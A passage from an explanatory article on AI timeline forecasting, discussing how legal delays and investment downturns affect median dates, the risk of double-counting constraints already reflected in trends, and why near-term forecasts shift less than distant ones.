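| 20% chance of a five-year legal delay | Only in the faster half of scenarios | 1.4 years later |
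| 30% chance of a 1.5-year downturn | Equally likely in fast and slow scenarios | 0.45 years later |
| 30% chance of a 1.5-year downturn | Only in the slower half of scenarios | No change |

Lawmakers are more likely to restrict AI when it is improving fast, so legal limits probably shift the median more than a simple average suggests. Investors, by contrast, are more likely to leave when AI disappoints them, and a downturn with that cause mostly delays milestones that would have been late anyway. The mean delay from the downturn is 0.45 years in both rows, but the median doesn't move in the last row.

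Downturns can come from higher interest rates as well as from disappointment, and one caused by higher rates could hit a fast scenario as easily as a slow one. Forecasters therefore need separate probabilities for the two kinds, even if both reduce spending by the same amount.

### Counting a constraint twice

A trend already includes the effects of whatever slowed progress during the period it measures. Suppose that AI companies have lost two months of progress a year to shortages and funding problems, so the trend reflects ten months of progress in every 12. If the losses grow to three months a year, the pace falls from ten months to nine, and a milestone five years away on the trend takes about 5.6 years. A forecaster who subtracts all three months from the trend counts two of them twice and gets 6.7 years.

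Halstead applies this reasoning to weaknesses in AI systems themselves. He suggests that poor judgment and imperfect alignment could become the bottleneck for an Automated Coder, but notes that the uplift trend should already reflect them, since they have held uplift down so far. The trend would slow only if judgment and alignment improved more slowly than technical skill and came to limit uplift. Power could become a tighter limit in the same way, because the trend includes past grid delays but not the effect of needing ten times as much power.

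Forecasters can also double count constraints when they adjust the dates from models with explicit inputs. The AI Futures Model's compute series already slows down because of expected limits on chips, investment and energy, so adding a delay for tight credit to the model's date partly counts the same slowdown twice. Adding a delay for a crash to a forecast with a hand adjustment, such as Halstead's for "unknown unknowns", raises the same problem because the adjustment may already cover a crash.

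The trend includes many small delays but no investment collapse or legal pause, so it is a mistake to assume that it covers every risk. Forecasters can reasonably treat ordinary shortages as already included in the trend and add separate probabilities only for events worse than anything in it.

### Why nearer dates move less

The earlier conversion reduced the near-term forecasts too much. It lowered the chance of arrival within two years from 20% to 12%, although companies have already ordered much of the compute they will use by then. If neither a downturn nor a law could delay anything in the first two years, the two-year forecast would stay at 20%. The five-year forecast would fall to 40% instead of 36%, and the eight-year forecast would still be 66%.

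Shorter timelines also leave less time for something to go wrong. With a 10% chance of a serious downturn each year, the chance of at least one is 19% over two years and 65% over ten. If slower compute growth reduces the pace of progress by a fifth, the remaining work takes 25% longer, which adds three months to a one-year wait and two and a half years to a ten-year wait.

In the AI Futures Project's comparison between real progress and the AI 2027 scenario, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if AI continued to progress at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. Slowing progress by a fifth therefore delays the Automated Coder by well under a year, because the milestone is so close.

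The compute and staffing assumptions push late dates even later. According to a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, the group projects that compute and staffing will grow more slowly over time, so scenarios in which AI needs more progress also have slower growth in these inputs. If the early scenarios turn out to be wrong, the remaining forecast is later and more uncertain.

Forecasters' own adjustments also move the late dates more than the median. In December 2025, Lifland allowed for model errors and data shortages, which moved his median for the Automated Coder by about a year and a half, from late 2030 to mid-2032. His 90th percentile, the date by which he gave the milestone a 90% chance of arriving, moved by 23 years, from 2062 to 2085.

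Davidson adjusted his simulations by hand for several factors, including lags in training and deploying AI and the possibility of sudden jumps in capability. His median time for the step from 20% to 100% of tasks in the general economy rose from 2.9 years to 3, and his 90th percentile rose from 12.5 years to 20. Sudden jumps would shorten that time, so the lags alone might have raised the median more.
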